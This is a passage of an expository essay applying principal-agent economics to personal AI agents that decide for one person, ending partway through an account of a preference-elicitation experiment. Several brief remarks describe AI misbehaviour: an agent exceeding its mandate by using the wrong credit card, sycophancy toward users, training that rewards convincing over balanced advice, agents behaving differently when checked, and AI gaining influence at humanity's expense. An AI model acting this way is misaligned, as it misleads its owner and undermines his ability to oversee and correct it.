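# Delegating everyday decisions to an AI agent: agency costs and whether the agent knows its principal

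## Agency costs when one person delegates to an AI agent

A personal AI agent is a language model with tools, memory and permission to act in one person's accounts. It can answer mail, move appointments, order lunch and pay for a flight. The person it decides for is the principal, and whoever makes the decisions is the agent. For most of the subject's history, agents were people, such as brokers, lawyers or managers running companies that other people own. Economic theory about these arrangements starts from the premise that letting someone else decide always has a cost.

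People have long hired agents for large, rare matters because a human agent's fee is too high for small ones. Software removes most of that fee, so small tasks such as replying to a dinner invitation become worth delegating too. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on AI agents in digital markets, describes users as trading decision quality against effort saved. Someone may be much better off accepting slightly worse lunches in return for never having to choose one. The difficulty is knowing which decisions are worse, and by how much.

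Agency costs arise, for example, when someone sells a house through an estate agent. The seller wants a high price, while the agent wants her commission. At 2 per cent, an extra $10,000 on the price brings the seller $9,800 and the agent $200, so she may prefer to close this week and move on to the next house. The seller sees the offers that arrive but can't see whether she failed to call potential buyers, a problem economists call hidden action, or moral hazard. He also had to choose her before he could fully judge her skill or honesty, which is hidden information, or adverse selection. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also lists non-verifiability, which occurs when the seller can see that she handled a viewing badly but may be unable to prove it to a court.

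Their contract is also incomplete. It sets a commission, a term and perhaps a minimum price, but has no clause for a cash buyer who offers $8,000 less and can complete before the school year starts. Nobody can write down every case in advance, so when the contract doesn't cover one, the agent has to guess what the seller would want or ask him.

### Monitoring, bonding and residual loss

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave the standard account of what all this costs. Their subject was the company, and they opened with Adam Smith's remark that directors who manage other people's money will not watch over it "with the same anxious vigilance" as partners watch over their own. But they defined the agency relationship broadly, as a contract under which one party engages another to perform a service and hands over some authority to decide, and they named the market for real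 estate among the examples. Agency costs, in their definition, are a sum:

agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching, checking and restricting the agent. Jensen and Meckling count budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as monitoring, along with observation. A home seller can monitor his agent by turning up unannounced at an open house or by forbidding any sale below $400,000. The agent bears bonding costs. She might, for example, buy insurance that compensates clients for her mistakes, or bind herself never to represent the buyer in the same sale. Residual loss is the money value of what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would have been best for him.

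Jensen and Meckling measure the residual loss after both sides have done all the monitoring and bonding that is worth doing. If another hour of checking costs the seller $50 and saves him $20, he should skip it and accept the loss. A well-run delegation therefore still includes some bad decisions, because preventing all of them would cost more than it saves.

Jensen and Meckling originally defined residual loss as the loss to the principal when the agent's decisions differ from those that would be best for the principal. They expected self-interest to be the usual cause, but their definition applies whatever the cause. They also noted that agency costs arise in any cooperative effort, including co-writing their paper. TheoryHub's *agency costs*, an entry in an online collection of academic theories, instead attributes residual loss to a divergence of interests between principal and agent,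 a difference that matters when the agent is a machine.

### What changes when the agent is software

The classic way to make a half-hearted estate agent work harder is to offer a better commission, such as 1 per cent of the price up to $400,000 and 20 per cent of everything above it. This works because the estate agent wants the money. A language model has no use for money, so promising it a bonus does not improve the flight it picks. Developers use rewards to train these systems, but that training is finished before the user signs in.

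Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe delegation to an AI agent as a principal–agent problem without divergent interests. They attribute the principal's losses to gaps in specification, in information and in what the principal can observe, and say that requiring human approval at the right points and narrowing the agent's authority reduces these losses. Their claim is based on a synthesis of theory, not on measurement. They list the harm per unreviewed action by agents in actual use among the quantities that no one has measured.

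The loss of incentive pay can matter even if AI agents do not shirk, because they may pursue the wrong goals. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that because AI agents, unlike most people, do not dislike work, designers might rule out shirking from the start, and with it the need to monitor for shirking. But they also warn that nobody can be sure what a system trained by machine learning is optimising. That warning matters more to someone about to give an agent their credit card, because the agent could search tirelessly and still book a 5 a.m. flight they did not want.

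LaCroix argues that, between people, conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal–agent problem. In the idealised model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes even a selfish agent serve the principal. An agent who shares the principal's aims exactly can still do the wrong thing if one of them knows something the other does not. In LaCroix's view, an AI system has no inherent values that could conflict with its user's, but its objectives come from people who cannot specify them completely, and that is enough to create a principal–agent problem. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) analyses the problem without reference to motives, treating the personal agent as a function from inputs to recommendations.

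Although the program itself has no interests that diverge from the user's, the companies behind it do. *AI Agents are not ready*, a legal analysis, points out that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape an agent's behaviour, so the relationship is not the two-party one that American agency law assumes.

Hidden action and hidden information both remain problems when the agent is an AI. The user sees a booking confirmation but not the forty flights the agent passed over. Hidden information takes a slightly different form than with a human agent, because the system the user assessed at the start may not be the one now working for him. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that act on their own initiative, notes that an artificial agent is not fixed at the moment of delegation. A developer can replace the model behind a personal agent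 overnight.

In the same paper, monitoring and bonding take the form of explanations, constraints, and records of what the agent did and what it had permission to do. Residual loss corresponds to a shortfall against the agent's mandate, which is a stricter test than finishing the task. For example, an agent that books the right hotel with the wrong credit card has completed the task but exceeded its mandate.

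Bonding is difficult with an AI agent because a program has no money or licence of its own to stake on its conduct, as a human agent can. Someone else has to provide the guarantee, such as a developer who offers a warranty or a company that accepts limits on what its product may do. Hadfield and Koh discuss a more radical possibility, legal personhood for AI agents, under which an agent could be sued in its own name. This would be useful only if the agent had assets that a court could seize. They also consider registering each agent to a human or a firm who answers for everything it does, but they note that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control.

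### Incomplete instructions and the principal's own secrets

Incompleteness is worse with an AI agent, and it enters at two points. Hadfield and Koh compare the reward a designer specifies for an AI system with a contract between principal and agent. Both are unavoidably incomplete, which is why a system can optimise hard for something its designer did not intend. The principal in that comparison is the designer, but a consumer who uses the system to shop must also convey his own preferences. Hadfield and Koh judge that stating these in full is as infeasible as writing a complete contract. The choices have too many dimensions. A hotel room with only ten yes-or-no features (breakfast, a quiet street, a desk, free cancellation and so on) comes in 1,024 combinations, not counting differences in price.

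The specification gap is the difference between what the principal wants and what the instructions contain. Human agents face this gap too, but they fill much of it with shared norms. An estate agent, for example, knows without being told not to bring buyers round during a funeral. Hadfield and Koh ask how designers might build AI agents with a similar competence and when an agent should defer to the human, but they leave both questions open.

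In their analysis of markets, a consumer whose agent wrongly guesses his preferences gets a worse basket of goods at fixed prices, just as if he had made the mistake himself. This is the loss that matters to one person delegating. Prices still reflect what people want if markets are large and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If many agents share a bias, such as favouring one marketplace, prices can drift away from people's preferences.

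In the textbook case, an estate agent knows more than her client about the local market and how hard she has worked. Those gaps remain when the agent is a personal AI, but the principal also has private knowledge that the agent needs. He knows, or half knows, that he will pay $60 to avoid changing planes but not $200, that he never books dinner with one particular colleague on a Friday, and that "sometime next week" to his sister means Sunday. An estate agent lacks this sort of knowledge too, but she needs much less of it than an agent that runs someone's week, because she is making one sale and most of what matters is the price.

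Giving the agent this knowledge has its own drawback. *Et Tu, Brute?* observes that the principal shares private information and expects trustworthy behaviour in return. Brunnermeier (2026), in a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium, sees a lasting imbalance developing, which he calls asymmetric understanding: agents can learn how people think and react, but people may be unable to understand the agents or confidently predict what they will do. If he is right, a principal who teaches the agent everything about himself does not understand the agent any better as a result.

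### Hayek's knowledge problem, moved indoors

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather the knowledge an economy runs on, because it is scattered among individuals. Much of it is also local, unspoken and changing by the day, which makes it hard to hand over. Markets work without gathering it because people respond to prices. When a bad harvest raises the price of coffee, shoppers buy less even if they have never heard of the harvest.

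In 2026, researchers who study automated electricity markets applied Hayek's argument to AI agents. In the markets they study, a thermostat or car charger bids for power on a household's behalf, using preferences the owner has entered, and adjusts itself to the resulting price. The researchers conclude that these devices move the knowledge problem from the market at large to the relationship between the person and the machine, together with the rules and safeguards that make the machine fit to rely on. The problem remains even though the devices process far more information than a person would bother with.

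People who bid for themselves don't have to explain what makes them comfortable, but a device that bids for them needs that information. The owner can enter some of it as limits and priorities, and the software can infer some more. He discovers the rest only when he wakes up in a cold bedroom and finds that he minds. Because people often learn what they want by seeing what they got, even careful instructions at the start will be incomplete. As transactions become cheaper, the costs of describing what one wants, monitoring the agent and settling who pays when something goes wrong become more prominent. The owner must also decide how much to trust the agent, since watching it constantly would save him nothing, but if he never checks, it can go wrong for a long time before he notices.

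The argument is conceptual, and its test case is an energy market, where an agent has relatively little to learn about its owner. A thermostat has to learn a comfortable range of temperatures and how much its owner will pay to stay within it. A personal agent that writes to the owner's friends has far more to learn, so the argument should apply to it more strongly.

One reader of a blog post about this work had an AI agent that handled hundreds of decisions a week, and commented that trust now depended on whether the agent knew its owner well enough for the owner to delegate safely. The reader had built an "identity layer" to help, but reported that deep personalisation then brought a 33–45% risk of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user. The economist who wrote the post replied that she, too, had doubted whether people know their own preferences well enough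 to communicate them in advance, but that working on the research had persuaded her she was overstating the difficulty. People cannot convey everything, but they can state parameters, check the results, and correct by trial and error.

The reply is reasonable but limited. It doesn't require the person to have complete self-knowledge, and it describes how people train a new human assistant. But it depends on the person noticing the errors, and a lunch that was merely all right prompts no correction. It also depends on the errors doing little harm.

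A hypothetical case shows how much depends on that last condition. In it, an agent makes 300 decisions a week for one person. For 290 of them, such as lunches, replies and bookings the person can still change, a wrong decision would lose the person $5. For the other 10, such as non-refundable travel and contracts, it would lose them $400. The small decisions add up to $1,450 a week and the large ones to $4,000, so about 3 per cent of the decisions account for nearly three quarters of the money at stake.

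Suppose the agent gets 5 per cent of both large and small decisions wrong. Suppose also that the person can check a decision in one minute, catches every error, and values their time at $30 an hour, so each check costs 50 cents. Without checking, the residual loss averages $272.50 a week. Checking all 300 decisions eliminates that loss but takes five hours, worth $150. Checking only the ten large decisions costs $5 and leaves a residual loss of $72.50 on the small ones, for a total of $77.50. As one would expect from Jensen and Meckling's definition, the cheapest option is to knowingly let 14 or 15 small mistakes through every week.

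Trial and error works well on those small decisions because the mistakes come daily, each costs $5, and the person can correct the agent's picture of him as he goes. At the same error rate, the large decisions produce about one mistake a fortnight. If he relied on trial and error there too, with no checks beforehand, he would need around twenty weeks to see ten mistakes, and they would cost him $4,000 in total.

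## When economic theory says to delegate

An AI agent that gets 5 per cent of its bookings wrong can still be worth using, because its owner makes mistakes too. He doesn't know which flights tend to run late, and finding out takes time. Whether he should delegate depends on how the agent's mistakes compare with his own. Economists have studied this comparison since the late 1970s, mostly for managers and subordinates. In the standard model, the subordinate knows something the manager doesn't but wants a slightly different outcome. The manager can decide alone, ask for advice and then decide, or let the subordinate choose, with or without limits.

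### Advice or authority

Suppose a manager has to drive to the airport and has an assistant who follows the traffic. Traffic adds between 0 and 100 minutes to the drive, with every value equally likely, and only the assistant knows today's figure. The manager wants to allow exactly that much extra time. The assistant hates rushing and would always allow 10 minutes more. The harm from a mistake is the square of the error in minutes, so being 20 minutes out is four times as bad as being 10 minutes out, and leaving too early is as bad as leaving too late.

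If the manager guesses, his best choice is to allow 50 minutes, which gives an average squared error of 100²/12, or about 833. If he lets the assistant choose, he always leaves 10 minutes too early, which gives a squared error of 100.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows why he would gain less than he might expect by asking her for the figure and then deciding himself. If he believed her figures, she would add 10 minutes to them. If he learned to subtract 10, she would add 20, and he would soon learn nothing from precise figures. Vaguer statements can still be informative. The paper proves that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the better-informed party divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth.

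In the airport case, the assistant can credibly tell him either "under 30 minutes" or "over 30 minutes", and he responds by allowing 15 minutes or 65. When traffic adds exactly 30 minutes, she would like him to allow 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. She prefers 15 when traffic adds less than 30 minutes and 65 when it adds more, so she has no reason to lie. The average squared error is 308, which is much lower than if he guessed but three times as high as if he let her decide.

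In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) concluded that, in general, a principal should delegate the decision rather than just ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is small relative to his uncertainty. The airport case shows why. If the assistant's bias is b minutes, the manager's expected loss is b² when he delegates and 208 + b² when she gives advice in two intervals. A smaller bias lets her use more intervals, but his loss is still lower if he delegates. Her advice becomes worthless once the bias reaches 25 minutes, but letting her decide is still better than guessing until the bias reaches about 29 minutes.

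The manager can do better still by limiting the assistant's choices. Bengt Holmström, whose work began this literature, studied principals who let an agent choose freely within a permitted range. In the airport case, the best range has a cap of 100 − b minutes, or 90 when the bias b is 10. The assistant then chooses freely until traffic adds 80 minutes. Above that she must choose 90, which is closer on average to what the manager wants than her own choice would be. The cap lowers the average squared error from 100 to 87. Tightening it further would raise the error again, and a cap of 80 would be no better than none.

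The average squared errors for three sizes of bias are:

| Arrangement | Bias of 10 minutes | Bias of 27 minutes | Bias of 35 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manager guesses | 833 | 833 | 833 |
| Manager asks for advice, then decides | 308 | 833 | 833 |
| Assistant decides freely | 100 | 729 | 1,225 |
| Assistant decides under the best cap | 87 | 467 | 653 |

With a bias of 35 minutes, free choice is worse than the manager's guess, but choice under a cap of 65 minutes is better than the guess. The best cap falls to 50 minutes, the same as the manager's guess, only when the bias reaches 50 minutes.

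In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) found that discretion up to a threshold is also the best arrangement when a long-lived principal deals with a succession of short-lived agents whose biases are small. A spending limit on a personal AI agent has the same form. It needs no bonus or threat, so it carries over to software more easily than a commission does. But the owner has to know which way the agent is biased, because a maximum price won't stop an agent from booking hotels that are too cheap and too far from the station.

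Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves a principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An assistant who expects a veto adjusts her proposals towards what the manager will accept, so they reveal less of what she knows. An AI agent that asks for approval before each purchase gives its owner such a veto. Dessein's argument applies only if the agent adapts its proposals to what the owner tends to approve, which could happen if developers train it on the owner's approval decisions.

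The advantage of delegation over advice also depends on having many possible choices. Suppose the owner must decide whether to renew a subscription and has no information of his own. The agent will recommend whatever it would have chosen itself. If the owner follows its recommendations, the result is the same as if he had delegated.

### Formal authority and unmeasured work

The person who gives final approval may have very little control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who knows nothing about the options usually has to accept what an informed subordinate suggests. In their analysis, conditions such as overload, urgent decisions and lenient rules shift real authority towards the subordinate even when the manager keeps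 formal authority.

Their model also gives a reason to hand over formal authority. A subordinate puts more effort into finding good ideas if her boss can't overrule them. This reason mostly disappears with an AI agent, which can search just as thoroughly whether or not its owner might reject the result. Real authority still drifts to the agent, though, and overload makes this worse. A person who receives 300 proposals a week and examines ten has formal authority over all of them but real authority over only those ten. Park (2026) argues similarly in *Behavioural feasible set* that when companies use AI for advice, a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign everything off.

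Holmström and Paul Milgrom examined a different problem in 1991, in which an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. If a company pays its travel assistant a share of every dollar she saves on fares, she will find cheap flights, some of them with six-hour layovers, because nobody measures how tired the travellers are when they arrive. Strong rewards for the measured task draw effort away from the unmeasured one, so the company may do better to pay her a flat salary. Park cites their work to argue that prudence, fairness and safety margins are hard to write into a contract, which is why organisations also rely on fixed prohibitions and rules about who reviews exceptions.

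An AI agent draws no salary, but its developers face the same problem when they decide what to reward in training. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) describes an AI adviser whose developers score it on how helpful its answers seem at the time. A human consultant wants the project to succeed because success will look good on her résumé, but the AI adviser's score is settled when the conversation ends, so the project's outcome can't affect it. Such scoring may favour convincing or surprising advice over balanced advice. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which a rational user gains nothing from an adviser that provides only accurate information.

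In that model, the user makes every final decision. An agent that makes bookings itself can observe more, such as whether a payment went through. Developers can reward it for successful payments, but it is harder to measure whether the user slept well in the hotel.

### When the agent has to guess the principal's taste

The airport assistant knew exactly what her manager wanted but had different aims. A personal AI agent may have no competing aims that matter and still make the wrong decision because it misjudges what its owner wants. Immorlica and colleagues model this problem as delegated search, in which only the user knows his preferences and only the agent knows the available options.

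A simple model, offered here as an illustration, shows how much this gap matters. Suppose a traveller needs a hotel, and the right amount for him to spend is the sum of two things:

ideal action = circumstance + taste

The circumstance is the going rate for a decent room in that city that week. Taste is how far above or below the going rate he likes to spend. The agent knows the going rate and has to estimate his taste. Its estimate is right on average, but individual estimates miss by an error e, whose variance is v. The agent also has a bias b, a constant lean towards dearer rooms. It therefore spends

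circumstance + taste + e + b

and misses the ideal by e + b. If the loss is the square of the miss, the expected loss is b² + v, because e averages zero and the cross-term 2eb drops out.

The traveller knows his own taste but not the going rate, which varies from trip to trip with variance s. If he decides alone, he does best to assume an average rate, and his expected loss is s. He also spends time on the decision, which costs him k. Delegation therefore pays when

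b² + v < s + k

Let one unit be $20, with s = 4, k = 1 and b = 1. The traveller's own guesses typically miss by $40, the agent leans $20 too high, and the time spent deciding is as bad for him as a $20 miss. His loss from deciding alone is 5. If v = 3, his loss from using the agent is 4, so he should delegate. If v = 5, it is 6, so he shouldn't. The two cases differ only in how well the agent knows him. Its typical error about his taste is about $35 in the first and $45 in the second.

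Even if the agent has no bias (b = 0), the traveller still faces a loss of v. Contracts and penalties can't reduce this loss, because the agent is already trying to do what the traveller wants. It falls only if the agent has better information about him.

Delegation also makes more sense when the stakes are low. Suppose each squared miss counts w times as much as it does for the hotel, while the time spent deciding still counts as 1. With v = 5, the expected loss is 6w from delegating and 4w + 1 from deciding alone, so delegating is better whenever w is below one half. For a lunch with a tenth of the hotel's stakes, the loss is 0.6 with the agent and 1.4 without it. For a contract with ten times the stakes, the losses are 60 and 41. The owner should therefore let the agent choose the lunch but not decide on the contract, even though its knowledge of the owner is the same in both cases. A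 person would probably spend more time on the contract, but deciding alone would still be better unless the total time counted for more than 20 units.

The inequality leaves out advice. The agent could report the going rate and let the traveller apply his own taste. If the report is honest, his only loss is the time spent reading it and choosing a room. Suppose that loss is 1, compared with 4 from delegating at v = 3 and 5 from deciding alone. In Dessein's model, delegation did better because the agent knew everything relevant and would not share all of it. Here the traveller has half of the relevant knowledge, so it makes sense for him to make the final choice. But advice takes time on every decision. For the lunch, at a tenth of the stakes, the loss is 0.4 from delegating at v = 3 and 1 from even a perfect report.

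### Agents that meet different problems

These comparisons assume that the principal and the agent would face the same decision. A capable agent may face different ones, because it can do things its principal can't, such as compare fares on forty airlines or spend two hours pursuing a refund. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds the range of things an agent can do, which it calls reach, to the agent's accuracy and the alignment of its values with the principal's.

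They show that a principal is right to trust an agent with every possible decision only if the agent meets a strict condition. Suppose she learned exactly what the agent believed and wanted. Whenever she then preferred one option to another, the agent would have to prefer it too. Few real advisers, human or artificial, would meet this condition.

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In one of the paper's examples, a principal thinks rain is as likely as not, and someone will offer her a bet that it will rain. Her agent can tell whether it will rain but is badly underconfident, putting the chance at 60 per cent when rain is certain and 40 per cent when it is impossible. If the bet would win her 10 cents or lose her 90, the agent will decline it even when rain is certain, and she would disagree with that choice if she knew what the agent's 60 per cent meant. She should still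 let it decide, whatever the odds, because it never does worse than she would on her own. When the odds are near even, it does much better, because it accepts only the bets that win.

In another example, Alice and Bob differ only in reach, meaning which boxes they have access to. They hold the same beliefs, want the same things and follow the same rule, which is to open a box if its average payoff is at least zero. Alice has access to three boxes. The three equally likely payoffs are −6, 3 and 9 in the first box, −8, −4 and 12 in the second, and −10, 2 and 3 in the third. She opens the first two and leaves the third shut. Bob has access to these three and two more, one that pays between 1 and 4 and one that always pays 5. If each is given one of their available boxes at random, Alice makes 0.67 on average and Bob makes 1.90.

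Alice should therefore let Bob act for her at any fee below about 1.23, although he is no wiser than she is. Bob also does better on the score Herrmann and colleagues use, which also penalises passing up a box that would have paid. He scores −1.57 and Alice scores −0.11, where lower is better. Alice could even gain from an agent who was trying to harm her, if his worst option were better for her than her own best.

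An agent's reach can also make delegation worse for the principal. Herrmann and colleagues mention that an AI system might enter high-stakes automated negotiations, which its principal never would. A person who books his own hotel doesn't have to negotiate with the hotel's software, but his agent might. The agent would then need to be good at negotiating as well as at choosing hotels, and its record of choosing hotels may be poor evidence of how well it negotiates.

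Herrmann and colleagues also object that the models of Dessein and of Aghion and Tirole assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for an AI system. In the hotel illustration, uncertainty about the bias raises the expected loss from delegating even if the average bias stays the same. Suppose the traveller thinks the agent's bias is equally likely to be 0 or 2 units. The average bias is still 1, but the average of b² is now 2. With v = 3, the expected loss from delegating rises from 4 to 5, which equals his expected loss from deciding alone, so he no longer gains by delegating.

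Their framework makes its own strong assumption, that both parties have consistent beliefs and preferences and always maximise expected utility. They concede that neural networks may not behave this way, but argue that if broad delegation is hard to justify even with such a consistent agent, it will be harder to justify with an opaque one. This argument supports their warning about universal delegation better than it supports their case for delegating particular tasks. An agent with inconsistent preferences might choose a hundred hotels well and then choose differently because someone worded the request differently.

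### Does the theory fit AI?

Economists built most of these models for people, and researchers disagree about how useful they are for understanding AI. One dispute began when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a future in which AI systems gradually gain influence at humanity's expense. The economist Robin Hanson took this to mean that AI agents would extract enormous agency rents. An agency rent is what an agent gains beyond the minimum needed to get the work done, because the principal can't fully observe its effort or ability. Hanson argued that economists already have a large literature on agency failures, and that anyone who thinks AI will be radically different needs to argue for it. Christiano replied that his scenario didn't require unusually high rents.

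Two researchers then reviewed the principal–agent literature and concluded that it settled little either way. Most of the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they cannot show that an AI system won't do something nobody foresaw. The models also rarely include an agent more capable than its principal. After a long search and conversations with contract theorists, the researchers found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. They also called the models brittle, meaning that a small change in the assumptions can reverse a conclusion.

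The models in this section support the last complaint. Delegation beats advice when the manager chooses a number of minutes, but the two work equally well when he chooses between yes and no. Advice is better once the principal knows something the agent doesn't. People who quote Dessein's result as a general rule for AI agents leave out the conditions it depends on.

Hanson answered that people can make this complaint about any theory, since all theories rest on partly false assumptions. He added that real employers are often unaware of what their employees might do, so if unawareness mattered so much, economists could build it into their models. The two researchers said that the economists they consulted saw little to learn from such models, because the conclusions follow almost directly from what the modeller assumes the principal has overlooked. That reply is weaker than it seems, because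 supply and demand is also a simple model with fairly direct conclusions, and economists use it every day.

Agency rents, which measure what agents extract from their principals, are the wrong thing to measure for a personal agent. If an agent misjudges its owner's taste and books a hotel he dislikes, he loses v even if nobody gains anything and the rent is zero. Studies of agency rents could therefore miss this loss, but it counts as residual loss in Jensen and Meckling's sense.

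Park also objects that standard theory assumes the principal can change the incentives, the monitoring or the rules if the arrangement goes badly. A company that uses a commercial AI model can change its own instructions, but not what the vendor trained into the model. Park calls this stacked delegation. He tested several models on 20 business decisions with two options each. Some had been through alignment training, which steers a model towards values its developer has chosen. A version of Meta's Llama model with this training was much less able than the version without it to change its recommendation when the context gave legitimate reasons to do so. Park studied companies, but an individual has even less power over the vendor. Some of the bias b may therefore be beyond the owner's control, however carefully he writes his instructions.

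Brunnermeier goes furthest, arguing that the asymmetric understanding he describes differs in kind from the asymmetric information of ordinary agency theory. An estate agent may know more than her client about local prices, but she thinks in terms he shares and could explain what she knows if she chose. An AI system may act on a picture of the world that can't be translated into human concepts. Brunnermeier's example is move 37 by the program AlphaGo in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional commentators thought the move was a mistake and saw its value only later.

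Brunnermeier lists four departures from the standard model. First, the agent's whole decision rule is hidden, not only its effort or ability. Second, the problem comes from an incomplete objective rather than laziness. Third, monitoring helps less because the principal can't interpret what it reveals. Fourth, the revelation principle, a theorem that lets economists consider only arrangements under which agents report their private information truthfully, no longer applies. An AI system's account of its own reasoning comes from the same opaque process it is supposed to explain. Brunnermeier calls such accounts cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that are free to send and can't be verified, like the airport assistant's.

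Brunnermeier offers this as an exploratory argument about an extreme scenario, and he thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. His paper contains almost no equations, as Reuters noted in *At Jackson Hole, global central bankers glimpse dystopian AI future* (2026), so it doesn't yet supply a rival model of when to delegate.

In his formal reply, *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, the University of Chicago economist Raghuram Rajan asks whether people are any easier to explain, or any better aligned, than AI systems. People in finance have long dealt with others whose reasons they can't inspect, so lenders ask for collateral, firms make managers put their own money at risk, and supervisors limit how much anyone can borrow. Rajan also doubts that the contest will be humans against AI, since people will have AI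 on their side too. Developers may also make the systems easier to interpret.

Rajan is right that delegation has never required fully understanding the agent. But the company behind a personal AI agent would have to provide any collateral.

Brunnermeier's discussion of aspirin suggests when an owner can rely on an agent he doesn't understand. Companies sold aspirin from 1899, but scientists explained how it worked only in 1971. Doctors could use it safely in the meantime because its effects were stable and it didn't adapt to being studied. An owner can treat his agent in much the same way when its behaviour is stable and he can judge the results. He can see that it keeps spending $20 too much without knowing why it chose a particular hotel, and from enough bookings he could estimate both b and v. Those estimates become unreliable if the developer changes the model, if the agent behaves differently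 when someone is checking, or if it starts making kinds of decisions he hasn't seen it make before.

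## Conveying preferences by instructions and by past choices

In the hotel example, the traveller gained from delegating when the agent's typical error about his taste was $35 and lost when it was $45. That error depends on how much of his taste he conveys to the agent. He can describe it in words, which economists call a stated preference, or let the agent see his past choices, which they call a revealed preference.

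Instructions and past choices both leave a lot out. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may follow this instruction exactly and buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if he had thought of it.

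He could add a rule for next time, such as no layover over five hours. Suppose that on the next trip, every flight within the rule costs $900 more than one with a layover of five hours and ten minutes. An agent that follows the rule would pay the extra $900. The traveller has in mind something closer to an exchange rate between hours and dollars, which he has never had to write down. The rate changes with the time of night and whether his children are with him.

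Lawyers know this problem as well as programmers do, as Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law*. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, proposed building AI systems that can fill such gaps as people do, by drawing on culture and law. A language model trained on enough human writing can probably predict that most people hate spending a night in an airport, but it can't infer from this how much a particular traveller would pay to avoid one.

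The agent can learn more about how its principal trades money for time from his past choices, but not enough to settle the rate. Suppose he once paid $700 for a flight with a two-hour layover when he could have had a nine-hour layover for $550. He gave up $150 to save seven hours, so an hour is worth at least $21 to him. On another trip he declined to pay $300 to save five hours, so an hour is worth at most $60. Now the agent must decide whether to pay $200 to save five hours, which is $40 an hour, and his past choices are consistent with either decision. They may also be misleading, because he might have taken the $700 flight only because the other one landed at 4 a.m.

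In principle, instructions could convey preferences better than past choices. A traveller who could state his exchange rate precisely, with all its exceptions, would settle every such case at once. Ellis and Huang, economists at Monash University, ran an experiment to find out which works better in practice.

### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

They recruited American adults online between February and April 2026. They kept 267 of the 296 who finished, dropping six whose prompts contained nothing useful (one wrote only "select A") and 23 who had pasted in text they might not have written.

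Each subject first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries that paid stated amounts of money with stated probabilities. The subject then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose between lotteries on their behalf. They had to spend at least a minute on it and could review their 13 choices while writing. Finally, they chose for themselves between the lotteries in 13 new, similar pairs. Ellis and Huang didn't tell them that these answers would be the test, so they had no reason to adjust their choices to match their prompt.

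Ellis and Huang then set up two agents for each subject, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Data-AI received the subject's first 13 choices, and Prompt-AI received only the subject's prompt. Ellis and Huang measured success by the match rate, the share of decisions in which the agent picks what the principal picks when deciding independently. Bonuses depended on one randomly drawn decision, made by either the subject or an agent, so a careless prompt could cost its writer money.

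Data-AI matched 74 per cent of the new decisions and Prompt-AI matched 71 per cent. The difference is unlikely to be luck (p < 0.001), but it is small, at less than half a decision out of 13. The other agents that Ellis and Huang tried help to put it in proportion:

| What the agent was given | Match rate |
|---|---:|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Two of the subject's easy choices | 68% |
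| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Most of the match rate does not depend on knowing the individual. An agent that knew nothing about the subject reached 65 per cent, presumably because people agree about many lotteries. The written prompt added six points and the past choices added nine. Judging how well an agent knows its owner therefore requires comparing its match rate with the rate it would achieve for a stranger.

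Claude seems to have used the 13 choices about as well as could be expected. Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model of risk-taking to each subject's choices, and its match rate was 75 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from Data-AI's. The remaining misses may occur because 13 choices don't contain enough information, or because some subjects would have answered differently on another day.

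Seeing two of a person's past choices between lotteries brought the agent up to Prompt-AI's level if the choices were hard, but not if they were easy. In easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payment, while in hard pairs the averages were close. Nearly everyone makes the same choice in an easy pair, so the agent learns little about the person from it. Similarly, an agent would learn little about a traveller from seeing that he prefers a cheap direct flight to an expensive indirect one.

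The match rate counts every mismatch equally, although some are far more serious than others. Picking the wrong lottery hardly matters when the two are nearly as good as each other. On the easy pairs, where a wrong pick is more likely to be a bad one, Data-AI matched 99 per cent of decisions and Prompt-AI matched 95 per cent, so Prompt-AI was wrong about five times as often. Each subject faced only two easy pairs in the test, but this difference may matter more to someone delegating than the three-point gap in the averages.

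### Why the prompts fell short

Prompt-AI might have done worse because text is a poor way to convey a taste for risk, or because people wrote poor text. To separate these explanations, Ellis and Huang had Claude write prompts too. For each subject, they gave Claude the 13 choices and the same instructions the subject had received. They then gave each Claude-written prompt to a new agent, which saw only the prompt.

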